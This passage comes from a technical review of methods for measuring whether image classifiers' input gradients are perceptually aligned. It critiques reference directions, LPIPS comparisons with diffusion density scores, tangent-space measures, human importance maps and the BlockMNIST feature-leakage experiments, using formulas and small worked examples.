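Perfect alignment with the one-image direction would be undesirable. If $\nabla f_k$ pointed exactly towards $r_k$ from every image, the logit would depend only on the distance between $x$ and $r_k$. The classifier would compare each photograph with ten fixed pictures, and targeted gradient ascent towards "frog" would lead to the same picture of a frog from any starting image.

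All three directions also contain $-x$, which fades out the current image. Suppose the pixel values are centred so that all images have the same length and are roughly at right angles to one another. The gradient $-x$ then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ with the one-image direction for every class, although it adds no features of any class. A network could get this value by adding a large multiple of $-\|x\|^2$ to every logit, which changes no predictions. The networks that Ganz and colleagues trained must have learned more than this, since their predictions under attack did change. Still, a cosine of 0.71 does not by itself show strong alignment.

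### A direction from Bayes' rule

The fourth direction comes from a diffusion model. Bayes' rule relates the probability of a class given a noisy image $x_t$ to the probability density of images in that class:

$$\log p(k|x_t)=\log p(x_t|k)+\log p(k)-\log p(x_t).$$

How common the class is doesn't depend on the image, so $\log p(k)$ drops out of the gradient:

$$\nabla\log p(k|x_t)=\nabla\log p(x_t|k)-\nabla\log p(x_t).$$

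The right-hand side is the difference between two density scores, one for images of class $k$ and one for images in general. A diffusion model can estimate both. Ganz and colleagues trained a single model to do this, with an extra label that stands for "any class".

A one-dimensional example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose two equally common classes have normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of −1 and 1. For the right-hand class, the class density score is $1-x$ and the general density score is $-x+\tanh x$, so the difference is $1-\tanh x$. At $x=2$, the class density score is −1, which points back towards the centre of the class. The difference is +0.04, because moving further right still makes the class slightly more certain. The two directions are opposite, so their cosine similarity is −1.

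Diffusion models work with noisy images, whereas these classifiers work with clean ones, so Ganz and colleagues assumed that a suitable amount of noise barely changes the log probability of the class. With very little noise, the two density scores are almost the same and their difference looks meaningless, while with a lot of noise the difference has little to do with the original photograph. They chose a level in between, where the directions looked meaningful, so this reference also relies on judgement by eye. Another mismatch is that their loss compares the Bayes direction, which is the gradient of a log probability, with the gradient of a logit.

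### How robust the trained networks were

The table shows the accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. In the middle column, the attack could change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. In the last column, it could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| | Unaltered images | Attack of total size 0.5 | Attack of 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
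| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Difference of density scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, total size 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

All four directions made the network far more robust, even though one used a single arbitrary photograph per class. Against the middle attack, the density-score direction came within about five points of adversarial training, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 15 points, compared with 7 for adversarial training. Against an attack twice that size, the density-score network kept 30.43% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 18.81%.

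The results depended heavily on the type of network. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the three directions based on representatives reached only 14% to 15% under the middle attack, while the density-score direction reached 61.02% and adversarial training reached 42.99%. On STL, which has larger pictures but only 5,000 training images, the density-score direction reached 65.96% and adversarial training reached 46.04%.

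Ganz and colleagues also found that networks trained with a larger $\lambda$ were more robust and that, judged by eye, their altered images looked more like the target class. Because $\lambda$ is a training weight, this result doesn't show that the cosine itself tracks what people see.

### Many acceptable directions

People would accept many different changes as making a dog look more like a cat, such as more pointed ears or a shorter muzzle. If the first entry of a vector represents the ears and the second the muzzle, a classifier with gradient $(1,0)$ has a cosine similarity of 0 with the reference $(0,1)$, although people would accept either change.

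Suppose there are $K$ equally acceptable directions at right angles to one another. If the gradient follows one of them and a researcher picks one at random as the reference, the expected cosine is $1/K$. If the researcher uses the average of all the directions instead, the cosine is $1/\sqrt K$. With 100 acceptable directions, a gradient that people would consider perfect gets 0.01 on average with the random reference and 0.1 with the averaged one. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence of poor alignment, but one far above chance is more informative, provided that people find the reference meaningful.

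That condition can fail even when the reference comes from a real photograph. Gaziv and colleagues found that mixing a real picture of the target class into an image, which is a step along the one-image direction, didn't change people's answers, but an equally large change along a robust network's gradient did. For changes of that size, the gradient was better aligned with perception than the reference was, so it would be a mistake to penalize the gradient for differing from the reference.

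Taking the best cosine over many references would reduce this problem but would also raise the chance level. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived how the smallest and largest angles among many random vectors behave. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the best of 5,000 independent random directions with 3,072 entries would have a cosine of about 0.066 with any given gradient. That is more than the 0.041 that the robust networks averaged with the shortest step. A best-of-many measure therefore needs a baseline that uses the best cosine over the same number of references.

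A researcher could also remove the part of the gradient that lies along the reference and alter images using only the remainder. The low cosine would reflect the choice of reference if people still recognized the target class in the altered images, and the gradient itself if they saw only grain.

### Choosing a reference by the robustness it brings

No reference direction is obviously correct, and choosing the one that makes networks most robust would be circular if researchers then used it to test whether robust networks have perceptually aligned gradients. They would have selected the reference for its connection with robustness, so finding that connection again would be little evidence about perception. Ranked by robustness, the density-score direction beats the class mean by eight points on the 18-layer network. But the ranking isn't stable, since the same class-mean direction gave 47%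 accuracy under attack in one type of network and 14% in another.

Ganz and colleagues avoided a related circular argument by not using attacked images to create aligned gradients. Training on attacked images is robust training, so its results can't be evidence that alignment leads to robustness. Their choice strengthens their evidence about what causes robustness, but it doesn't validate cosine similarity as a measure of what people see.

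Alignment with a reference can accompany robustness even when the data aren't images. The formula for alignment and robustness holds almost exactly for the points on the two spheres. Ganz and colleagues also trained a small network on points along a line in two dimensions, and using the nearest-neighbour direction as the reference raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.5%. They use "perceptually aligned" here to mean faithful to the known shape of the data, which is a reasonable property to measure but doesn't involve human perception.

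Researchers could compare candidate reference directions without measuring robustness. They could add each one to the same photographs, keeping the total change equal, and ask people who don't know the target class what they see. This would test the references before anyone used them to judge a classifier.

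## Similarity to a generative model's estimate

Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model's estimate of the density score as their reference. The density score describes how to change each pixel to make an image more probable. They turned this estimate and the classifier's gradient into pictures and measured how similar the pictures looked. As far as they knew, nobody had previously compared robust gradients numerically with an independent estimate of the density score. Ganz and colleagues also used a direction from a diffusion model, but as a training target, and they compared vectors by angle.

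### From a denoiser to a density score

A denoiser $D(x,\sigma)$ receives an image $x$ that contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and outputs its best guess of the clean image. If "best" means the lowest squared error, the ideal guess is the average of all the clean images $z$ that could have produced $x$, weighted by how probable each one is. The density of noisy images is

$$p_\sigma(x)=\int p(z)\,\mathcal N(x;z,\sigma^2I)\,dz.$$

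Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to $x$ multiplies it by $(z-x)/\sigma^2$. Dividing the result by $p_\sigma(x)$ turns the integral into the weighted average above, so

$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(x)=\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The density score is therefore the correction that the denoiser makes, divided by the variance of the noise. For example, suppose an image has one pixel, whose clean values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With $\sigma=0.5$, the best guess for a noisy value of 2 is $2/1.25=1.6$. The density score is $(1.6-2)/0.25=-1.6$, which points towards the more common values.

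If $x$ is a clean photograph, the denoiser has no noise to remove, so it removes fine detail that it can't distinguish from noise. The density score is then roughly a picture of that detail with the sign reversed. This picture very likely follows the outlines in the photograph.

Srinivas and colleagues used noise levels of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixel images. They picked the levels at which the density score looked best, before running any comparisons with classifiers, so they could not tune the noise to the results. But a reference chosen by appearance may favour other maps that look good for the same reasons. For full-size ImageNet photographs, they shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and used the ImageNet-64 diffusion model, so the density score had about a twelfth as many pixels as the usual 224 by 224 input.

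### How LPIPS compares two pictures

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, developed LPIPS to measure how similar two photographs look. The version that Srinivas and colleagues used passes both images through AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and compares the results at several layers. Layer $l$ produces a vector of features at each position $(h,w)$ on a grid of size $H_l\times W_l$. LPIPS rescales each vector to length 1, giving $\hat y^l_{hw}$ for the first image and $\hat y^l_{0hw}$ for the second, and computes

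$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\big\|_2^2.$$

The vector $w_l$ contains one weight per feature, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If all the weights are 1, each squared difference equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. LPIPS then also uses cosine similarity, but between a network's features instead of pixels.

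Zhang and colleagues fitted the feature weights $w_l$ to human choices. People saw a photo patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The training set had about 151,000 such examples, with two judgments each. The distortions included noise, blur, colour changes, compression, shifts and warps, as well as the outputs of 96 networks trained to restore damaged images. Zhang and colleagues kept AlexNet's weights fixed and adjusted only $w_l$, so that the two distances would predict which version people chose.

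Most of LPIPS's agreement with people comes from AlexNet, not from this fitting. Averaged over six test sets, AlexNet's unfitted features agreed with 68.9% of the judgments. Plain pixel distance agreed with 63.2%, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. The features closed about half the gap between pixel distance and people. On the outputs of real image-processing algorithms, fitting the weights added only 0.3 percentage points to AlexNet's 65.0%.

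### Turning gradients into pictures and distances into similarities

According to its instructions, the published software, *lpips 0.1.4* (Zhang, 2021), takes RGB images, so researchers need a rule for converting a gradient into colours. Srinivas and colleagues don't state their rule in the paper or its supplement, although the choice of rule could affect the results.

Suppose the rule assigns black to the lowest entry and white to the highest. If one map has entries from −1 to 3 and another from −3 to 1, pixels with zero gradient appear dark grey in the first and light grey in the second. A background that has no influence in either map would then appear in different shades. Showing zero as the same grey in every picture would avoid this.

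Srinivas and colleagues report one minus LPIPS as the similarity, so higher values mean a closer match. Identical pictures have a similarity of 1, but 0 has no special meaning, because the LPIPS formula doesn't limit the distance to 1. No formula gives the value for two unrelated maps either, so only differences between classifiers are easy to interpret.

### Similarity rises with robustness, then falls

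Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using three methods: a penalty on the size of the input gradient, random noise added to the images, and adversarial training. They varied the strength of each method and trained ten networks per setting, differing only in random seed. With all three methods, similarity to the density score rose as the networks became more robust, peaked at an intermediate strength, and then fell.

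The full-size ImageNet experiments used existing adversarially trained networks of the same design, and similarity rose with robustness over the available range. The ImageNet-64 experiments used networks trained for the study, some of them much more robust. Similarity again fell at the highest strengths of adversarial training, along with accuracy.

The fall is more informative than the rise, because a measure that only tracked robustness would have kept rising. It also resembles two results obtained without LPIPS: Gaziv and colleagues found that a moderately robust network changed people's answers most, and Margeloiu and colleagues saw noise return to their gradient maps at the strongest training. But past the peak the networks also classify much worse, so their gradients may match the density score less closely just because the networks have learned less about the images.

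### A gradient with no influence on predictions

On ImageNet and ImageNet-64, Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradient of the predicted class's logit with a density score for images of a given class. For the main CIFAR-10 results, they compared the sum of the gradients of all ten logits with a density score for images in general.

The summed gradient has no influence on the network's predictions. If $\bar f$ is the average of the $C$ logits, then

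$$\sum_{i=1}^C\nabla f_i(x)=C\,\nabla\bar f(x).$$

Adding the same function to every logit changes no prediction, but it could replace $\bar f$ with any other function and so turn the summed gradient into any image. The summed gradient contains only this arbitrary part, while a single logit's gradient also contains a part that matters for the decision.

Training hardly constrains the free part either. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i$, minus 1 if $i$ is the correct class, and these derivatives add up to zero over the classes. If the last layer computes $f=Wh+b$ from features $h$, ordinary gradient descent on this loss therefore leaves the column sums of $W$ at their random initial values, although weight decay can shrink them. This makes the summed gradient the gradient of a random combination of the features $h$. It can show whether those features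 are smooth or grainy, but not which pixels favour one class over another.

If the logits are read as log densities, the probability of an image regardless of its class comes from the summed class evidence $S(x)$, not from the plain sum of the logits, which Srinivas and colleagues intended to represent it. When a network is 99% sure of "ship", $\nabla S$ is almost the same as the gradient of the ship logit, while the gradient of the plain sum weights the ship and frog logits equally.

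Repeating the CIFAR-10 comparison with the predicted class's logit and with a density score for a given class made no qualitative difference, so the rise and fall don't depend on using the sum. But if a gradient without class information produces the same curve as one with it, the measure may mostly reflect the general look of a network's features.

### Using LPIPS on gradient maps

LPIPS was a sensible choice for comparing pictures, but it is based on human judgments of photographs. Zhang and colleagues used small patches so that people would focus on low-level similarity rather than on what the picture shows. A gradient map can therefore get a good LPIPS value for having the right texture, even if nobody could recognise an object in it.

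The fit to human judgments doesn't always carry over to new kinds of pictures. When Zhang and colleagues let training change all of a pretrained network's weights, agreement with people improved on artificial distortions but fell on the outputs of real algorithms. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) tests only photographs, yet it reports that AlexNet's original features predicted people's quality ratings of blurred images slightly better than LPIPS did. Gradient maps are much less like photographs than the images in either test.

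Robust networks have smoother gradients than standard ones. If the density score is also smooth, blurring a standard network's gradient could raise its similarity to the score without adding information about the object. As with cosine similarity, pairing each gradient with the score for a different photograph would show how much of the gain comes from smoothness.

LPIPS may also penalize small differences in position, because it compares features at the same place in both pictures. If a gradient map shows an ear one pixel further left than the density score does, people would probably see the same ear, but the features could differ. The training distortions included shifts, so the fitted weights should reflect some human tolerance for them. However, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports successful attacks on LPIPS that moved parts of an image imperceptibly.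 These attacks searched for the most damaging changes, so the results don't show how much ordinary misplacement would affect the LPIPS score of a gradient map.

Srinivas and colleagues report no human ratings of their pairs of maps. To test the maps directly, researchers could reuse the design of Zhang and colleagues, showing people a density score and two gradient maps and asking which map is closer to the score. They could then check how often LPIPS matches people's answers. Srinivas and colleagues also report no results for other types of classifier or for other noise levels on the same dataset. Ganz and colleagues found large differences between a residual network and a vision transformer trained on the same reference directions, so the peak might also differ with another architecture.

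### The share of the gradient in the tangent space

Srinivas and colleagues connect perceptual alignment with a second quantity, which needs neither LPIPS nor a density score. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values, known as the data manifold. The tangent space at an image contains the directions that stay on this surface for a small step. Let $P_x$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto the tangent space at $x$, and let $v=\nabla f(x)$. The share of the gradient in the tangent space is

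$$T(x)=\frac{\|P_xv\|^2}{\|v\|^2}.$$

The share is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to that space. For a random direction, the share averages $k/D$, where $k$ is the dimension of the tangent space and $D$ is the number of pixel values.

The true tangent space is unknown, so Srinivas and colleagues estimated it with an autoencoder, which compresses each CIFAR-10 image to 128 numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Varying those numbers changes the reconstruction, and the directions of change form a tangent space with 128 dimensions. Random directions would have an average share of $128/3072$, or 4.2%, in this space.

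### Why off-manifold robustness is the same quantity

A classifier is relatively off-manifold robust if noise at right angles to the tangent space changes its output much less than unrestricted noise does. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small noise, this is equivalent to having a gradient in the tangent space. Let $u$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. For small $\sigma$, the output changes by approximately $\langle v,u\rangle$, whose average square is $\sigma^2\|v\|^2$. Let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of $u$ outside the tangent space. It changes the output by $\langle v,u_{\text{off}}\rangle$, which has an average square of $\sigma^2\|v-P_xv\|^2$. Therefore

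$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\to\;\frac{\|v-P_xv\|^2}{\|v\|^2}=1-T(x).$$

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, the tangent space is the first axis, and the gradient is $(2,1)$. The tangent space's share of the squared gradient norm is $4/5$. Noise on both pixels produces an average squared change of $5\sigma^2$, and noise on the second pixel alone produces $\sigma^2$, so the ratio of the second to the first is $1/5$.

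A strong correlation between the tangent-space share and off-manifold robustness is therefore not evidence for a theory of perceptual alignment. With small noise, the correlation would be perfect for any classifier, including one whose gradients looked like static. Srinivas and colleagues correlate off-manifold robustness with the LPIPS measure, and that correlation isn't circular in this way.

Srinivas and colleagues changed images by a fixed distance, either within the tangent space or at right angles to it, and measured how much the network's output changed. Networks trained with little or no regularization were more sensitive to changes outside the tangent space than to changes within it. Stronger regularization reduced sensitivity to changes outside the tangent space until it fell below sensitivity to changes within it, which stayed roughly constant. The researchers treat this crossover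 as the start of the regime in which gradients are perceptually aligned.

The crossover occurs at a low value of $T$. A random step of length $s$ within the tangent space produces an average squared change of $s^2\|P_xv\|^2/k$, and a step of the same length outside it produces $s^2\|v-P_xv\|^2/(D-k)$. The two are equal when $T=k/D$, the chance level of 4.2%. For small steps, a gradient with 95% of its squared length outside the tangent space would therefore be past the crossover. The networks with little regularization had shares below chance, probably because their gradients are fine-grained and an autoencoder mostly reproduces smooth structure.

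Srinivas and colleagues also suggest why robust training would have this effect. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient is the sum of penalties on the part within the tangent space and the part outside it. Real images lie on the manifold, so a network can shrink the outside part and still tell them apart, but shrinking the inside part makes the classes harder to distinguish. A moderate penalty should therefore mainly remove the outside part, and a strong one should also reduce accuracy. This fits the curves, in which accuracy fell together with sensitivity inside the tangent space, although Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't rigorous.

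### Measurements on face classifiers

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures the cosine of the angle between a gradient and its projection onto the tangent space, which is the square root of the share defined above. The researchers were studying how generators help reconstruct a classifier's training images, and they estimated tangent spaces from those generators. If a generator turns $k$ numbers into an image, the derivatives of the image with respect to those numbers span a tangent space of at most $k$ dimensions.

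For standard face classifiers, the cosines were only slightly above the chance level of $\sqrt{k/D}$, which was 0.090 for a generator of small images and 0.058 for one of large images. During reconstruction, the classifier became steadily more confident in the target class, but the cosine stayed low. A classifier's confidence is therefore weak evidence of whether its gradient lies in the tangent space.

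In another experiment, Peng and colleagues used a pretrained autoencoder to estimate the tangent space at real photographs and fine-tuned the face classifier FaceNet to raise the cosine. The table shows the standard network and three fine-tuned versions. The shares are the squares of the cosines.

| | Cosine | Share in tangent space | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction (expected) | 0.144 | 2.1% | – |
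| Standard network | 0.175 | 3.1% | 96.5% |
| Aligned, model A | 0.253 | 6.4% | 94.9% |
| Aligned, model B | 0.339 | 11.5% | 93.8% |
| Aligned, model C | 0.406 | 16.5% | 91.8% |

Peng and colleagues report that the gradient maps showed clearer facial structure as the cosine rose. Even in model C, more than 80% of the gradient's squared length was outside the estimated tangent space. This suggests a map can look meaningful with a fairly low share inside that space, or that the autoencoder's 256 dimensions miss many directions that people consider natural. The share inside also depends on $k$, since a tangent space with more dimensions captures more of any vector, so researchers should compare it with chance before comparing studies.

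To save computation, the fine-tuning used the sum of the logit gradients, as Srinivas and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues justify this with a proof that the cosine for the sum can't exceed the average cosine for the separate classes, but the proof contains an error. If the tangent space is the first axis and two logits have gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, each gradient has a cosine of 0.71, but their sum is $(2,0)$, with a cosine of 1. Their difference, which determines the prediction, is $(0,2)$, with a cosine of 0. Training on the sum can therefore produce high alignment without moving the difference into the tangent space.

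### The density score as a stand-in for the ideal gradient

Srinivas and colleagues would have preferred to compare gradients with those of a Bayes optimal classifier, which gives the true probability of every class for every image. Such a classifier isn't available for photographs, so they used the density score as a proxy, arguing that the score and the optimal classifier's gradients both lie in the tangent space of the data manifold.

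Whether the density score does so depends on the noise level. Suppose clean images have two pixels, the first with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the second always 0, so that the tangent space is the first axis. The density score at $(x_1,x_2)$ is

$$\Big(-\frac{x_1}{1+\sigma^2},\;-\frac{x_2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

At the point $(1,\,0.1)$, just off the manifold, the density score at a noise level of 0.5 is $(-0.8,-0.4)$, with 80% of its squared length in the tangent space. At a noise level of 0.1, it is $(-0.99,-10)$, with only 1% in the tangent space. At low noise, the density score mostly points back towards the manifold instead of along it. Real photographs never fit an estimated manifold exactly, so it would help to know the tangent-space share of the density scores themselves, but Srinivas and colleagues don't report it.

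The proxy also conflicts with their main hypothesis. They divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is independent of the class. If cats and dogs appear equally often in front of every kind of background, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The hypothesis is that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they highlight the signal alone.

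A Bayes optimal classifier meets this condition, according to their second theorem. In the earlier formula from Bayes' rule, the density score for images in general is a weighted average over the classes, so the classifier's gradient is

$$\nabla\log p(i|x)=\nabla\log p(x|i)-\sum_jp(j|x)\,\nabla\log p(x|j).$$

If the distractor adds the same vector $d(x)$ to the density score of every class, it contributes $d(x)-\sum_jp(j|x)\,d(x)$ to the classifier's gradient, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. But Srinivas and colleagues use only the first term, $\nabla\log p(x|i)$, as their reference, so $d(x)$ remains in it.

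Suppose an image has two pixels, the first showing the animal and the second the background. The animal pixel has a mean of 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, the background pixel has a mean of 0 for both, and all the standard deviations are 1. At the image $(0,2)$, the density score for dogs is $(1,-2)$, because a more typical dog picture would have a higher first pixel and a less extreme background. The Bayes optimal gradient for "dog" is $(1,0)$. This is the gradient that the hypothesis describes, but its cosine similarity with the density score is only 0.45. A classifier with gradient $(1,-2)$ would have a cosine similarity of 1, even though the larger component of its gradient is on the background pixel.

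The density score for images in general, which was the reference in the main CIFAR-10 results, is even worse in this example because it equals $(0,-2)$, which is entirely distractor. Subtracting it from the density score for dogs gives $(1,0)$, the ideal gradient, so the difference that Ganz and colleagues used as a training target is closer to the theory. Srinivas and colleagues describe the density score as the best proxy they had, but they used diffusion models of both kinds on CIFAR-10 and could have computed the difference. The difference might have been too noisy to use, since Ganz and colleagues had to choose the noise level carefully to get a meaningful direction.

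The theorem needs a stronger assumption than the definition of the distractor provides. The distractor must be independent of the class even when the signal is known. Suppose the class is "same" when two pixels are both bright or both dark, and "different" otherwise. If both brightness levels are equally common, neither pixel alone carries any information about the class, so the definition would allow one of them to count as the distractor, although a Bayes optimal classifier needs both. Backgrounds in photographs may not satisfy this stronger assumption, because an animal's outline depends on the contrast between the animal and what is behind it.

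Some datasets have no distractor. Srinivas and colleagues give the example of a dataset with many varied classes, where every background correlates with some class. This may well describe ImageNet. For such a dataset, the density score contains no distractor, but it can still differ from the ideal gradient. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the two pointed in opposite directions.

Srinivas and colleagues offer another justification for the density score, based on Srinivas and Fleuret's interpretation of a logit as a log density. Under this interpretation, a high similarity would mean that the classifier has learned something about what images of class $i$ look like. But a good model of dog photographs also models the grass in the background, so this justification and the signal hypothesis imply opposite things about backgrounds.

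## Checking gradients against regions known to matter

If researchers know which pixels matter in an image, they can test whether a gradient marks those pixels, for example the animal rather than the grass behind it. They can ask people to point out the important regions, build images in which only one part carries information, or remove pixels and measure how much accuracy a classifier loses. None of these tests requires anyone to judge how a gradient map looks.

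### Maps of what people find important

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses human importance maps from two games. In both, a player selects the regions of a photograph that seem important for recognizing the object, and a partner tries to identify the object as quickly as possible as those regions appear on a blank canvas. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player selects it.

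In the first game, Clicktionary, the partner is another person, and the maps cover 200 ImageNet photographs. In the second, ClickMe, the partner is the image classifier VGG16, and the maps cover 196,499 photographs. Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable. A player who wants VGG16 to classify a photograph quickly may also learn to select whatever VGG16 responds to, so the ClickMe maps may not be fully independent of image classifiers.

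People mostly selected the faces of animals and the parts of objects that make them usable, such as the blade of a shovel. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) found that Clicktionary maps were at best weakly related to maps of visual salience, which show what catches the eye.

### Correlating gradients with human maps

Fel and colleagues compared the ClickMe maps with the input gradients of 84 ImageNet networks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the values in each map with their ranks. For $n$ pixels without ties, it is

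$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps. If the human map ranks four pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 and the gradient ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the correlation is $1-12/60=0.8$. Capping a few extreme values or rescaling a map, which can transform its appearance, has little or no effect on this number.

People also disagree with one another. Fel and colleagues split the players into two random halves 1,000 times and found an average correlation of 0.66 between the halves' maps. They divided each network's average correlation by 0.66 and called the result its human alignment. The best network, DenseNet121, reached 38%, or a raw correlation of about 0.25.

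Alignment can exceed 100% because the map from all the players is less noisy than a map from half of them. Under the usual assumptions about random error, the full map's reliability would be $2\times0.66/(1+0.66)\approx0.80$. A network that matched the underlying human preferences perfectly would then have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.80}\approx0.89$ with the full map, or an alignment of about 135%. Dividing by a constant doesn't change how the networks rank, but "38% aligned" makes a network sound closer to people than it is.

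The gradients of only 42 of the 84 networks matched what people selected better than a control that ignored the photograph. The control was the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is brightest near the centre because photographers tend to put the object there.

Some of these low values may come from pixel-level noise in the gradient rather than from networks relying on the wrong regions. Suppose an object fills a quarter of the image, and people mark exactly that quarter. Suppose also that the gradient is Gaussian noise, independent at each pixel, with a standard deviation twice as large on the object as elsewhere. The absolute values of its entries then have a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the human map. Averaging them over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels raises the correlation to about 0.75, the highest value possible here given the ties in the human map. A comparison of networks should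 therefore include blurred versions of their maps.

### Accuracy, robustness and human alignment

Among the more accurate networks, human alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had an alignment of 22%, the same as BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. The trend also appeared with the Clicktionary maps. Fel and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks may partly exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that tend to occur with a class. Grainier gradients could also produce the trend.

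Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on gradients. They showed 199 people photographs with 1% to 100% of the object's pixels visible, chosen in order of importance, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. They gave the networks the same images and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels appeared. Again, the more accurate networks tended to be less like people, so grain can't be the whole explanation.

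Training can avoid the trade-off. Fel and colleagues trained four networks with an extra loss term that penalised differences between the gradient and the ClickMe map at several levels of blur. This raised a vision transformer's alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. The gain in alignment is expected because the transformer was trained on that measure, but it also became more like people in the animal experiment, which wasn't part of its training.

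The 84 networks included 13 that their developers had trained to resist noise or attacks, but the main text gives no separate result for them. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, tested a different kind of robust network. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance the input moves:

$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le\|x-z\|.$$

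Suppose such a network chooses between two classes by the sign of $f$. Since $f(z)=0$ at any point $z$ on the decision boundary, the distance from $x$ to the boundary is at least $|f(x)|$, and no perturbation smaller than this can change the predicted class.

Serrurier and colleagues trained these networks with a loss based on optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible. They prove that, for the ideal solution, the line along the gradient at $x$ passes through the image of the other class that the optimal transport plan pairs with $x$. The step from $x$ to that image resembles the shortest step used by Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, except that the plan minimizes the average distance over all pairs rather than the distance for each image.

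Serrurier and colleagues followed the ClickMe procedure and report that their 1-Lipschitz networks had the highest human alignment of more than 100 networks, surpassing even a ResNet-50 that Fel and colleagues had trained on human maps. The 1-Lipschitz version of ResNet-50 was only 67% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 75% for the ordinary version. Doubling its parameters raised its accuracy to 70%. The 1-Lipschitz networks were better aligned than other networks of similar accuracy, so their lower accuracy doesn't explain the result.

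The ClickMe comparison shows only that the gradient tends to be large where people clicked. That isn't enough to support Serrurier and colleagues' conclusion that these networks are less prone to relying on spurious correlations. The result also comes from a particular combination of architecture and loss, so it doesn't show that adversarial training has the same effect.

### Images with a known uninformative half

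Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, needed no human judgments because they built images in which they knew what mattered. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, placed one above the other in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square pattern of lines in every image.

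Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions, so they based their decisions on the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues also found that the null block contained a much higher share of the largest gradient entries for the standard networks. The pattern held for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits together.

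They call their explanation feature leakage, meaning that a standard network's gradient for an image marks where the digit appears in other images as well as where it is in that one. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The standard networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit.

A simplified version of their data shows how this can happen. Each image has five positions, one of which contains $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, while the others contain 0. A classifier can simply add up the positions:

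$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5.$$

The classifier's gradient is $(1,1,1,1,1)$ for every image, including $(1,0,0,0,0)$, where four of the five positions are empty. Shah and colleagues prove that the same pattern can occur in an extremely wide network that separates the classes by the largest possible margin.

The gradient here correctly shows that a value in the second position would affect the output, but someone who reads the map as a list of the pixels behind this prediction will be misled. Shah and colleagues make the same point about BlockMNIST, where a digit in the null block would affect the output.

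Training a classifier to be robust can remove the leakage. If an attacker lowers every position of $(1,0,0,0,0)$ by 0.35, the sum becomes $1-5\times0.35=-0.75$ and the prediction flips. If the classifier instead ignores values between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ and counts only the excess beyond that range, the original image gives an output of 0.5 and the attacked one gives 0.15, so the prediction does not change. The gradient at the original image is then $(1,0,0,0,0)$, which marks only the occupied position. Shah and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a network to resist changes of 0.35 per position.

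### Noise on a planted letter

Srinivas and colleagues used a similar design to test their hypothesis about signal and distractor. Their images contain a handwritten digit and a fixed letter "A", in random order. They added noise to only the digit or only the letter and measured how much the network's output changed. The ratio of the two changes is the network's relative noise robustness. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

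This experiment measures robustness directly and the gradient only indirectly. With weak noise, the ratio compares the total size of the gradient on the two parts, but not its pattern within them. With stronger noise, the result also depends on how the network behaves further from the original image, where the gradient may differ. Srinivas and colleagues displayed the gradient maps but judged them by eye.

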